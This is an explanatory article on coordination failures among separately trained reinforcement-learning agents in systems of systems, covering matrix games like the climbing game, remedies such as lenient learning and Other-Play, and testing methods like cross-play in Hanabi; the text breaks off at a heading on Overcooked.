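# Coordination failures among reinforcement-learning agents in systems of systems, and how to test for them

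## Systems of systems, learning agents and the meaning of a coordination failure

A system of systems is a set of independently managed systems, each able to run on its own, whose owners join them to do what none can do alone. Examples include the Internet and an air-defence network that several military services run jointly. Some of the systems in such a set may make decisions using software trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a rule of behaviour through trial, error and reward instead of receiving it from a programmer. When programs learn their rules separately, the combination can fail even though each program does its own job well, because the choices that suit each one individually do not fit together. This is called a coordination failure, and it is hard to test for because engineers usually check each part before assembly, which can miss the problem completely.

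### Maier's five traits

Maier (1998) pointed out in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* that, by the textbook definition of a system, even a personal computer is a system of systems, since its disk drive and monitor are systems too. He therefore added two conditions. *Operational independence* means that the constituent systems still do useful work for their own customers after they are separated. *Managerial independence* means that separate organisations acquire and run the constituent systems, and keep running them for their own purposes while the systems are part of the whole.

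Three more traits usually accompany these two. *Evolutionary development* means the whole is never finished, because constituent systems join, leave and change on their own schedules. *Geographical distribution* means the constituent systems exchange information, not power or materials. *Emergent behaviour* is behaviour of the whole that no constituent system could produce alone.

The Internet has all five. A university's network serves its own staff even when the outside connection is down. The university pays for the network and runs it, and no central body can force a standard on it, although the large carriers can refuse traffic from a network that misbehaves. Networks attach and detach at will, and they exchange packets of data. The World Wide Web, which its designers planned for exchanging scientific data, grew on top of these networks into something that no single network provides.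 Maier also described a harmful kind of emergence. Every node on the Internet makes its own routing decisions, which leaves the network prone to collective problems. The protocols contain no learning, yet designers still had to choose their parameters carefully to keep the network from collapsing.

Writers disagree on whether all five traits are necessary. *Looking back and forward* (Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo, 2024) requires all of them. Maier requires only the two kinds of independence, so whether an air-defence system qualifies depends on whether a single authority buys and commands it, not on whether it sits on one warship or spreads over hundreds of square miles. *Brittle by Design* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for coordinating missions, follows Maier in treating the two kinds of independence as the core and the other three traits as further description. That ranking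 suits the study of coordination failures. Separate ownership stops anyone from training or testing the constituent systems together, while distance matters mainly because it adds delay and reduces the data they can exchange.

### Agents that learn in company

An *agent* is a decision-maker that observes part of its surroundings and chooses actions. In reinforcement learning it receives a number after each action, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. The resulting rule, usually a neural network, is its *policy*. A widely used method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate a little towards what actually happened:

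Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) states that these estimates converge under minor assumptions for a single agent that can see the whole state.

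*Multi-agent reinforcement learning* trains several agents in an environment they share. Amato describes the cooperative version with a model that goes by the name of a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Its parts are easier to see in an example that Cavalcante and colleagues use, in which drones belonging to different city councils fly out together to watch a flood. Suppose that each drone flies on a learned policy. The model then consists of:

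- a set of agents, here the drones;
- a set of states, each a full description of the situation, with every drone's position and battery charge and the height of the water;
- for each agent i a set of actions A_i, such as turning, climbing or holding position, so that one action from every drone at the same moment makes up a *joint action* **a**;
- a transition function T(s, **a**, s′), the probability that the joint action **a** turns state s into state s′;
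- for each agent a set of possible observations, with the probability of each, since a drone's camera covers only a part of the flood;
- a reward function R(s, **a**);
- a horizon, which is the number of steps until the end, or a discount factor.

T and R both take the joint action as input, so a drone cannot predict the result of its own action without assuming something about the other drones' actions. It can base that prediction only on its own past observations and actions.

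When R gives the whole team one number, the agents are cooperative by construction. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a more general model, the stochastic game, in which each agent has its own reward function and the agents' aims may coincide, conflict or partly overlap. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that both arrangements have drawbacks. An individual reward reflects what that agent did but may lead it away from the common goal, while a shared reward gives all agents the same goal but doesn't show whose action earned it. Individual rewards fit a system of systems more naturally, because each owner has its own mission. *Agent-Based Modeling of Systems of Systems* (2026) even defines two constituent systems as managerially independent only if their missions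 do not overlap.

Finding the best set of policies is feasible only for toy problems. For example, two drones might each have five possible actions, two possible observations and only three steps to fly. Each drone can have seven different observation histories when it makes a decision (one at the start, two after the first step, four after the second), so it has 5^7, or 78,125, possible policies, and the pair has about 6.1 billion combinations. In the general case the problem is, in Amato's words, "essentially doubly exponential". Training produces a set of policies that did well enough in practice runs, but a better set may exist.

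How agents fail depends a good deal on how they train. In *independent training*, each agent runs its own learning procedure and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Each agent can use any single-agent method, and independent training is the only option when the agents have no common simulator. But the other agents are learning too, so an action that worked one week may not work the next, after they have changed their policies. This is called *non-stationarity*, and it can keep independent Q-learning from converging. Researchers still do not know which assumptions would guarantee convergence.

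Amato shows that an independent learner's estimate of the value of one of its own actions is an average over its partners' actions during training, weighted by how often they took each one. The estimate therefore depends on actions the agent never observes. This matters more once the agents are in service, because if an agent's partners are replaced, its estimates still reflect the old ones.

The most common remedy is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, a central program sees the full state and everyone's actions, and uses them to score each agent's choices with a function Q_i(s, a_1, …, a_N). In operation, each agent chooses actions without the central program, using its own policy and observation, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. (Gross and colleagues instead use "centralised" to mean a single network whose weights all the agents share.)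 The method removes much of the uncertainty from learning. But it assumes that all that data can be collected in one place, which *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, warns may be infeasible where privacy matters or the setting is fully distributed. Competing firms that guard their software face this problem. The benefit also does not extend to a partner that another company trained separately.

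### What counts as a coordination failure

Gross and colleagues define a coordination failure among trained agents as a failure caused by incompatible choices, rather than by one agent's inability to act well alone. Each agent picks the action it estimates to be best, but their joint behaviour still defeats the shared objective.

Coordination can fail even when the agents' value estimates are correct. Suppose that two drones can search the east or west bank of a river and do well only if both pick the same one. Each bank is equally good for a drone if its partner also picks it, so each drone's estimates correctly show a tie. The estimates give the drones no way to break the tie, so they may choose different banks. Amato illustrates this with a pair of value functions of this kind. In some small payoff games, learners also settle firmly on the wrong pair of actions.

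In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, designers can build a strong player without knowing whom it will meet, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) contrasts this with common-interest settings, which have many good but incompatible solutions, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right.

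In an experiment from the same work, researchers tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model, on different driving conventions. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A pair of untuned models failed in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the tuned pair failed in 31 of 40, consistently leaving no clear path for the emergency vehicle. The tuning used written examples rather than reinforcement learning. The control was also an untuned pair rather than two models tuned on the same convention, so the figures cannot fully separate the effect of clashing conventions from any other harm the tuning did. Still, the gap is large, and a clash is the most likely explanation.

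When two self-driving cars from different makers are side by side and block an ambulance behind them, the blockage can have causes other than a coordination failure, and those causes need different repairs.

| Kind of failure | What happens on the road | Traits that make it likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | One car's policy does not recognise the siren, and would not on an empty road either | Operational independence |
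| Component fault | One car's policy chooses correctly, but the steering motor has seized | Evolutionary development, geographical distribution |
| Conflict of goals | One car holds its lane because its reward counts only its own passenger's time | Managerial independence |
| Coordination failure | The left-hand car pulls right, the right-hand car pulls left, and together they close the gap | Managerial independence, evolutionary development, geographical distribution |

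Safety engineers distinguished faults from bad interactions long before learned policies became a concern. Nancy Leveson's introduction to the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a hazard analysis method, assumes that accidents can come from unsafe interactions among components "none of which may have failed". Replacing parts or adding spares does not prevent such accidents.

The line between a coordination failure and a conflict of goals is less sharp. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "miscoordination" only for agents with the same objective, and "conflict" for agents with different objectives that miss an outcome that would have left some better off and none worse off. Few owners in a system of systems have identical objectives. But two cars on one road both lose so much in a crash that their rivalry over who gets ahead matters little, and the paper treats such a case as miscoordination.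 Mobile-network programs that push one setting in opposite directions to meet different targets are closer to conflict. In practice, the useful question is whether the agents would still have failed if they had all received the same reward, because if so, rewriting the rewards will not help.

The right-hand column of the table is based more on the definitions than on any measurement. Managerial independence appears twice because separate owners have separate aims and also train their agents apart, so agents first encounter each other's conventions in service, after each team has reached its own more or less by accident. Evolutionary development puts a partner's habits out of date, and each new release can also introduce an ordinary bug. Distance means that an agent must guess what the others have seen or are about to do, and it adds communication links that can break. Operational independence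 has a milder influence. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, notes that constituent systems are often already in service and that their developers built many of them for other purposes. A policy that is excellent at the job its owner had in mind can still be poor at the job the whole system requires. Emergent behaviour, the level at which a coordination failure becomes visible, is missing from the column because it causes none of the four.

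### Why tests of the parts do not test the whole

A *test case* is a starting situation, or a sequence of disturbances, that testers give the trained agents. A *test oracle* is the rule for deciding whether the run counts as a failure. Both get harder to create as the number of agents grows.

Ten agents with five actions each have 50 individual actions between them, which a tester could try in an afternoon. But they have 5^10, or 9,765,625, possible joint actions at one moment in one state, and about 95 trillion possible sequences of joint actions over two successive moments. These counts overstate the difficulty of testing, since many of the combinations never arise and many others are harmless, but no one knows in advance which ones are harmless.

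Designers can reduce the problem by cutting links between the parts. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) dispute the sociologist Charles Perrow's pessimistic view that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and react to each other quickly. They agree with him about where the danger lies, but argue that simpler designs with looser links can usually achieve the same basic goals. Air traffic control, whose record seems to them to support Perrow's account, is safe because its designers deliberately divided the airspace into sectors that do not interact, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Where this separation works, testing one sector provides some evidence about the whole system. The separation also reduces efficiency somewhat,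 and efficiency is often the reason for joining the systems in the first place.

If updates leave each of ten constituent systems with an old and a new release in the field, there are 1,024 possible combinations, of which the testers may have run one or two. According to SEBoK's entry, each constituent system follows a development cycle tied to its own users, the cycles do not line up, and end-to-end testing after every change is prohibitively costly for a large system of systems. Sometimes nobody has the money or the authority to order a joint test. Owners then rely on simulation, or on data from actual operation, which can show a failure only after it has happened. Outdated tests are more of a concern with learned policies than with hand-written software, because a learned policy may rely on patterns in its partners' behavior that are not in any interface document.

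The oracle is the least visible of these difficulties. Each owner knows what its own system should do, but sometimes nobody decides what the whole should do. SEBoK's entry ranks systems of systems by how much central direction they have, from "directed" ones, which a central manager runs for a specific purpose, to "virtual" ones, which have no central management and no agreed purpose. A virtual system of systems may have no common standard for calling a run a failure. A dangerous event such as a collision is easy to recognise, but slow traffic, wasted fuel and poor coverage of a flood zone are matters of degree.

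Researchers often use reward in place of an explicit requirement. Gross and colleagues run the trained team from many random starting states, record the total reward of each run, and set a threshold θ at either μ − kσ (the mean less k standard deviations) or a low quantile of the results. A test case fails if its total reward falls below θ. The rule is easy to apply and works in any environment, but the threshold comes from the team's own results, so a uniformly bad team gets a low threshold. A low total also cannot show whether the agents' choices clashed or one agent played badly, as Gross and colleagues acknowledge. Telling these apart takes further evidence, such as a log of near-collisions or a second run from the same start with different partners.

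### Testing, proof and a row of clean runs

Testing means running the system on chosen cases, in the field or in a simulator, and observing what happens. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets a stated requirement in every case the model covers, including cases no tester would have thought of. A proof therefore gives assurance that no finite set of tests can. But the guarantee holds only while the model's assumptions do, such as that messages arrive within a tenth of a second or that a partner keeps its present policy. Like testing, formal verification faces the oracle problem, because it needs an exact requirement to prove, and it takes more computation as the joint action space grows.

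One failed test shows that a system can fail, while passed tests only limit how high its failure rate is likely to be. Suppose that each run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n runs in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n runs without a failure, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n runs would all pass less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

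Three hundred test runs without a failure bound the failure rate at about 1%, and 3,000 bound it at 0.1%. Even after 3,000 such runs, a fleet that meets the tested situation 10,000 times a day could fail ten times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million runs without a failure.

The rule also holds only under conditions that are easy to break. The runs must be independent, so a thousand time steps within one run do not count as a thousand runs, and neither do a thousand runs from nearly the same starting point. The runs must also cover the conditions the system will actually meet, in the right proportions, so failure-free runs in daylight give no bound for the night. Testers who deliberately look for dangerous situations will usually find failures sooner, but if they find none, 3/n does not apply to everyday operation, because they did not sample everyday operation.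 The bound also applies only to one fixed set of policies. Strictly speaking, n goes back to zero when one owner updates one agent, even if the other nine are unchanged.

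## Two learners that settle on the wrong joint action

Coordination failures are easiest to analyze in games small enough to write down in full. In the games below, two agents repeatedly choose actions at the same time and receive the same reward. Even with no conflict of interest and plenty of practice training together, they can settle on joint actions that earn much less than the highest reward available.

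### The climbing game

In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) gave two agents, A and B, three actions each. Both agents receive the reward in the table cell where their choices meet. The margins show each action's average reward against a partner that chooses at random.

| | a0 | a1 | a2 | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
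| b1 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| b2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Average for A | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

The best pair of actions is (a0, b0), which gives a reward of 11, but neither agent is given the reward table. Each runs Q-learning on its own actions, which in a game without states amounts to keeping a running average of the rewards that followed each action. Both agents explore heavily at first, so each in effect faces a partner that acts at random, and it learns the average reward of each of its own actions against that partner. A's estimate for a0 heads towards −6.33, because B plays b1 a third of the time and the reward for (a0, b1) is −30. Action a2 carries no penalty and averages 3.67, so A comes to prefer it. B comes to prefer b2 for the same reason.

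Exploration then fades. Claus and Boutilier's agents chose each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and T is a "temperature". A high T makes the choice almost random. As T falls, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate more often. The pair first settles on (a2, b2), worth 5. While A keeps playing a2, B can get 6 by playing b1, and it switches after enough samples. With B on b1, A does better with a1, which is worth 7.

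The learners settle on (a1, b1). If A alone changes its action, the payoff to both agents drops to −30 or 6, and if B alone changes, it drops to −30 or 0. Such a pair is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. The pair worth 11 is also a Nash equilibrium, but to reach it from (a1, b1), both agents would have to change their actions at the same time.

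Suppose B no longer plays b2, and plays b0 with probability p and b1 otherwise. Then a0 earns A an average of 11p − 30(1 − p), or 41p − 30, while a2 earns 6(1 − p). So a0 beats a2 only when p is above 36/47, about 77%. B's threshold is slightly lower, at 30/41 or about 73%, because b2 earns nothing against either a0 or a1. Each agent's half of the best pair is therefore worth choosing only if its partner plays the other half at least about three-quarters of the time. But an agent that picks at random one time in ten plays any particular action it does not favour only about 3% of the time.

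This mechanism is called *relative overgeneralisation*. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) defines it as the preference for a worse equilibrium because each agent's action in it does better when matched with arbitrary actions by the partner. The climbing game is a slightly indirect case, since the average payoffs first draw the agents to (a2, b2), and they move from there to the equilibrium worth 7.

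In most runs, the learners settle on the wrong joint action. Plain Q-learning found the pair of actions worth 11 in 1,661 of Wei and Luke's 10,000 runs, and in 16% of 500 trials in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012). Both teams had tuned the learner's settings for the game before these runs.

Rewards are also noisier in larger teams. Matignon and colleagues point out that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one is exploring is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. At ε = 0.1, that is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten. In a game with heavy penalties for mismatches, an agent in the larger team would be penalized for good actions much more often because a teammate was exploring.

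### The penalty game

A second game from the same 1998 paper separates relative overgeneralisation from a plain tie. The number k is zero or negative.

| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | 10 | 0 | k |
| b1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| b2 | k | 0 | 10 |

With k = 0, averaging does no harm. Against a random partner, a0 and a2 each earn 3.33 and a1 earns 0.67, so both agents correctly learn that a0 and a2 are the good actions. But there are two best pairs, (a0, b0) and (a2, b2), and the agents earn nothing if they play (a0, b2) or (a2, b0), as with the two drones and the two river banks. Wei and Luke call this miscoordination, and Matignon and colleagues call it the Pareto-selection problem.

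Agents that learn together usually settle by chance on one of several equally good joint actions. In a simpler game with two equally good pairs of actions, Claus and Boutilier found that independent learners coordinated quickly and reached each pair in about half of the trials. One agent happens to favor one action, the other adjusts, and both come to choose that pair consistently. Agents trained separately can't adjust to each other in this way.

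Making k more negative brings back the other mechanism. The average for a0 is (10 + k)/3, which drops below the safe action's 0.67 once k is less than −8. Claus and Boutilier expected agents facing k = −100 to end up almost always on the safe pair worth 2, and in their experiments, with 100 trials at each setting, agents reached the best pairs less often as the penalty grew. But Matignon and colleagues got plain Q-learning to a best pair in 97% of trials at k = −100 by tuning how exploration decreases over time. They also found that changing one setting of that schedule could make a successful experiment fail, so a good result from independent learners may depend more on the schedule than on the method.

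### Remedies and where they fail

An *optimistic* learner avoids averaging by raising its estimate of an action after a good reward and ignoring bad ones, on the assumption that a bad reward was the partner's mistake. It therefore values a0 at 11, the best reward it has received. To deal with ties, the version that Matignon and colleagues tested also keeps its current action until another has a strictly higher estimate, so two such agents settle on the first good pair of actions they find. They reached the best pair in the climbing game in every trial.

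Random rewards mislead optimistic learners. In one variant of the game, the pair worth 7 instead gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an optimistic learner judges the pair by the 14 and prefers it to the pair worth 11. The success rate fell to 7% in Matignon and colleagues' experiments and to 28% in Wei and Luke's.

A *lenient* learner ignores most low rewards at first and fewer as it gains experience. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has its own temperature T, which falls by 0.5% each time the agent takes that action. The agent always learns from a reward at or above its current estimate for the action, but it learns from a lower one only with probability 1 − e^(−1/(θT)), where a larger θ makes it more lenient. With θ = 1, the agent learns from about 2% of lower rewards at the starting temperature of 50 and 39% by the time T reaches 2. Lenient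 pairs found the best joint action in 9,999 of 10,000 runs of the original game, 9,930 of the variant with the lucky 14, and 9,016 when every reward was random.

Those are strong results, but Wei and Luke set θ separately for each version, at 10 million, 1,000 and 10. Whoever picks the value needs some idea of how noisy the rewards will be. Both agents also need to be lenient. When Wei and Luke paired a lenient learner with a plain Q-learner, the two found the best pair of actions in 27 of 10,000 runs, far fewer than two plain learners did. With a "hysteretic" partner, which lowers its estimates more slowly than it raises them, the lenient learner succeeded in 7 runs, although two hysteretic learners had succeeded in all 10,000. The lenient learners' partners ran on default settings, so poor tuning may account for some of the drop. Still, the drop is a concern for a system of systems, whose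 owners choose their own training methods.

Agents can also learn the value of joint actions. Claus and Boutilier's *joint-action learners* observed their partner's actions and estimated all nine cells of the table. In their first experiment, the simple game with two equally good pairs, they did only slightly better than independent learners. They learned the value of each pair, but chose their own action by averaging these values over the actions they expected from their partner, so they still had the original problem.

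Agents did better when they valued each action by its payoff with the partner's best matching action, weighted by the chance that the partner would choose that match. In a preliminary test on the penalty game with k = −10, this method reached a best pair every time, while ordinary exploration sometimes ended on the pair worth 2. The method needs agents that can observe each other's actions, and its tables grow quickly. For seven agents with six actions each, Matignon and colleagues count 42 values per state in total for independent learners and 6^7, or 279,936, for each joint-action learner.

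*Value factorisation*, a form of centralised training with decentralised execution, is meant to avoid that growth by building the team value from one value per agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the agents' values together. QMIX allows any combination in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team value. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained both on the climbing game, with 30 runs each. VDN never scored above 6 a round, and QMIX reached 11 only in outlying runs.

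A sum of per-agent values fitted equally to all nine cells of the payoff table ranks each agent's actions by their average payoff, so it would choose (a2, b2), as the untutored learners do at first. QMIX is more flexible, but it still requires each agent to rank its own actions in the same order whatever the partner does. In the climbing game, A's best action is a0 if B plays b0 and a1 if B plays b1, so no fixed ranking is correct in both cases.

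A single controller that picks both actions at once avoids these difficulties. Both such controllers that Bhustali and colleagues trained consistently reached 11. But a system of systems normally has no one who could run one.

### Redundancy in maintenance planning

Three-by-three games are artificial, so Bhustali and colleagues built a maintenance problem to test whether anything like them occurs in engineering. The system has four components, each with its own agent. A component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and at each step its agent does nothing, inspects it or repairs it. Repairs cost between 30 and 90 and inspections between 3 and 8, plus 4 for sending anyone out. Inspections of a component that has not failed are correct 80% to 90% of the time. A failure of the whole system costs 750.

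The system works as long as at least k of its four components work. At k = 4 it is a *series* system, in which any single failure stops the system, and at k = 1 it is a *parallel* system, which needs only one working component. With only four components, a conventional planning program with information about all of them can compute a near-optimal plan to compare the learners against. Bhustali and colleagues trained nine algorithms ten times each and kept the best run of each. In seven of the nine, the agents choose their actions separately. The table compares those seven with the near-optimal plan and with the best simple inspect-and-repair rule that a search could find. The middle rows and the absolute figures come from averaging the costs listed for each algorithm.

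| Components that must work | Near-optimal cost | Average extra cost of learned teams | The same, in per cent | Extra cost of the best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 (series) | 747.5 | 2.0 | 0.3% | 22% |
| 3 of 4 | 303.9 | 6.6 | 2.2% | 18% |
| 2 of 4 | 138.6 | 7.8 | 5.6% | 15% |
| 1 of 4 (parallel) | 50.4 | 5.2 | 10.3% | 39% |

The percentage loss rises steadily with redundancy, and the trend held in systems of two and three components and with a smaller failure penalty. This is partly because a system with spares is much cheaper to run, so the same waste is a larger percentage loss. The absolute loss jumps as soon as there is any redundancy, peaks at two of four and then falls. This suggests that having spares makes coordination harder, but it is less clear whether each additional spare makes it harder still.

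Spares matter because they make the right action for each agent depend on what the other does. In a two-component version, suppose both components have failed, repairs cost 50 and 30, and a system failure costs 240. In a series system, both agents must repair. In a parallel system, one working component is enough, so only the cheaper repair is worth making. If neither agent repairs, the system fails, and if both do, they waste 50.

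When each agent averages over its partner's two choices, repairing beats doing nothing by 240/2 − 50 = 70 for the first agent and by 240/2 − 30 = 90 for the second, in both the series and the parallel system. Agents that learn only these averages cannot tell the two systems apart, so they repair in both. Bhustali and colleagues prove this for VDN in the one-step game and show that QMIX also fails to represent the best joint action in the parallel case.

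Lack of information explains only part of the loss in the full benchmark. In most of the seven algorithms, an agent knows only about its own component. DCMAC gives every agent information about the whole system and leaves each to choose its own action, but it still lost 6.8% in the parallel system. A learned controller that chose all four actions jointly lost less than 1%.

### Convergence as test evidence

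Engineers commonly stop training when the reward levels off and the policies no longer change. Claus and Boutilier prove that in games like theirs, both independent and joint-action learners come to play some equilibrium with a probability that approaches one. The conditions are mild. Learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace, and exploration must become ever rarer without stopping entirely. The result does not establish which equilibrium the learners reach. The reward curve should therefore level off whether the agents have found the joint action worth 11 or the one worth 7, so the levelling off does not show which one they found.

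Several ordinary checks have the same weakness. At (a1, b1), changing either agent's action alone makes the result worse, so each agent passes a test of its own decisions. The reward threshold of Gross and colleagues would not flag the pair either, because it depends on the team's own results.

Comparison with existing practice can also make learned agents look better than they are. In the parallel maintenance system, the learned teams cost about a fifth less than the best simple rule, which would satisfy most customers who had no near-optimal plan for comparison. The best team even looks well coordinated. Two of its agents repair their components every five steps, one three steps after the other, and the other two let their expensive components fail, as the near-optimal plan also does. But the team never inspects any components, and it costs 6.3% more than the near-optimal plan.

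Retraining from scratch several times is a better check, and it takes little effort if a simulator is available. On the climbing game, about one run in six of plain Q-learning finds the joint action worth 11, which shows that the other runs settled on a worse one. But the check works only if at least one run finds a better joint action. In Bhustali and colleagues' runs, DCMAC consistently settled on the pair worth 7, and an engineer who saw only those results would probably have taken the agreement between runs as a sign that nothing was wrong.

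Testers can tell whether the learners have settled on the wrong joint action by comparing their performance with an independent estimate of the best the whole team could do, even on a simplified version of the problem. Making that estimate requires a model of every component in one place, which separate owners may not want to supply. The computation also becomes too large after only a few components. The planner in the maintenance study could handle at most four.

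## Partners trained apart: Hanabi and Overcooked

The agents in the climbing and penalty games learned together, so each was at least used to the other's habits. Agents from separate owners have not trained together. Each team happens to settle on one of several equally good ways to play, called its *convention*, and an agent can fail with an equally skilled partner that follows a different convention.

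In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) posed a problem they called *zero-shot coordination*, which is to train agents separately so that they work well together the first time they meet. The agents' designers may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on how to play any particular game. One of the paper's examples was self-driving vehicles from several firms, which meet in new traffic situations every day.

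### The lever game

Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they score nothing. The nine 1-point levers look identical, with no numbers or positions to agree on.

A team trained in *self-play*, where its members only play each other, settles on one of the nine and scores 1 every time. A second team, trained separately, also settles on one of the nine. When a member of one team plays a member of the other, the chance that their levers match is 1/9, so their expected score is about 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both had learned to choose the tenth lever, which scores slightly less in training but is the only one that two agents trained apart can both single out.

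Hu and colleagues' method, *Other-Play*, leads agents to choose the tenth lever. It uses a game's *symmetries*, the ways of relabelling its states, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected total reward when the two players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ, so each agent trains with a partner whose labels change at random from one episode to the next.

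When an agent favours one of the nine levers, its partner now ends up on a random one of them, so the agent earns 1/9 on average during training too. Reshuffling does not affect the tenth lever. An agent that chooses the tenth lever with probability q, and one of the nine otherwise, earns 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9 on average, which is highest at q = 1. In the experiments, Other-Play agents chose the tenth lever both in training and with partners they had not trained with.

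Both owners have to use Other-Play. An Other-Play agent paired with a self-play agent never chooses the same lever and gets no reward, whereas two self-play agents have an expected reward of 0.11. The designers must also know the symmetries and supply them to the training program. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, Other-Play could do no better than choosing at random, for an expected reward of 0.1. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses cases like this with agents that observe where their partner directs its attention and settle on a shared choice during the encounter. This requires the partner's attention to be observable, which may not be the case with a competitor's software.

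### Hanabi with strangers

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They build five stacks, one for each colour, in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players have a limited number of hints, each of which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. Three wrong plays end the game. Because hints are scarce, players do better when they give each hint extra meaning. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the game as a test for artificial intelligence, with self-play and play with unknown partners as separate tasks.

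The standard test for zero-shot coordination is *cross-play*, which works as follows:

1. Train several teams from scratch by the same method, changing only the random seed or details such as the size of the network.
2. Pair the first player of team i with the second player of team j, run many games, and enter the average score in row i, column j of a matrix.
3. Average the diagonal cells, where both players come from the same team. This is the self-play score.
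4. Average the remaining cells to get the cross-play score. The gap between the two scores measures how much the teams lose when they play with strangers.

Hu and colleagues trained twelve teams per method and ran 10,000 games for each cell. The Simplified Action Decoder, then the strongest reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi, scored 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Adding Other-Play, with the five colours as the symmetry, raised cross-play to 15.32. Adding a training task in which agents predict which cards are playable raised it further, to 22.07. Self-play stayed close to 24 in all three cases, so testing agents only with their training partners could not have revealed the differences between these methods.

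In one clash, an agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another team took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Other-Play removes conventions that treat one colour differently from another, but it leaves some others in place. One Other-Play agent used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that stays the same however the colours are shuffled.

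A cross-play matrix also contains less evidence than its size suggests. With twelve teams, each team appears in 22 of the 132 off-diagonal cells, so one bad team can drag down the average. Dropping the worst team raised the 15.32 average to 18.28. Ten teams can be split into only five pairs that share no team. If all five pairs coordinate well, the 95% upper bound on the proportion p of pairs that would fail is still about 45%, from (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05. Running more games with the same five pairs does not lower that bound.

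Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its cross-play score was a poor predictor of its score with people.

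Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) later closed the cross-play gap in Hanabi almost completely with a much simpler change, described in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. They used PPO, a standard training method that includes a small bonus for keeping an agent's choices random, and made the bonus several times larger. After training, they removed the randomness, so each agent always took the action it rated most probable.

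| Players | Small bonus: self-play | Small bonus: cross-play | Large bonus: self-play | Large bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A small game shows why randomness helps. Two players get 2 points each if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, and lose 2 points if one chooses 1 and the other chooses 2. If either chooses action 3, they get 1 point. Ordinary learners drift towards action 1 or action 2, and the drift reinforces itself. A large bonus for randomness keeps each player's choices evenly split between the two. Choosing 1 or 2 then earns nothing on average when the partner also chooses 1 or 2, so action 3 becomes the best reply.

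Forkel and colleagues prove that in an idealised setting, with a separate entry for every situation and exact calculations, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy. Agents then play as well with strangers as with their training partners, but the policy they share can be a bad one. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between play with strangers and play with training partners closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

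### Overcooked and unfamiliar states

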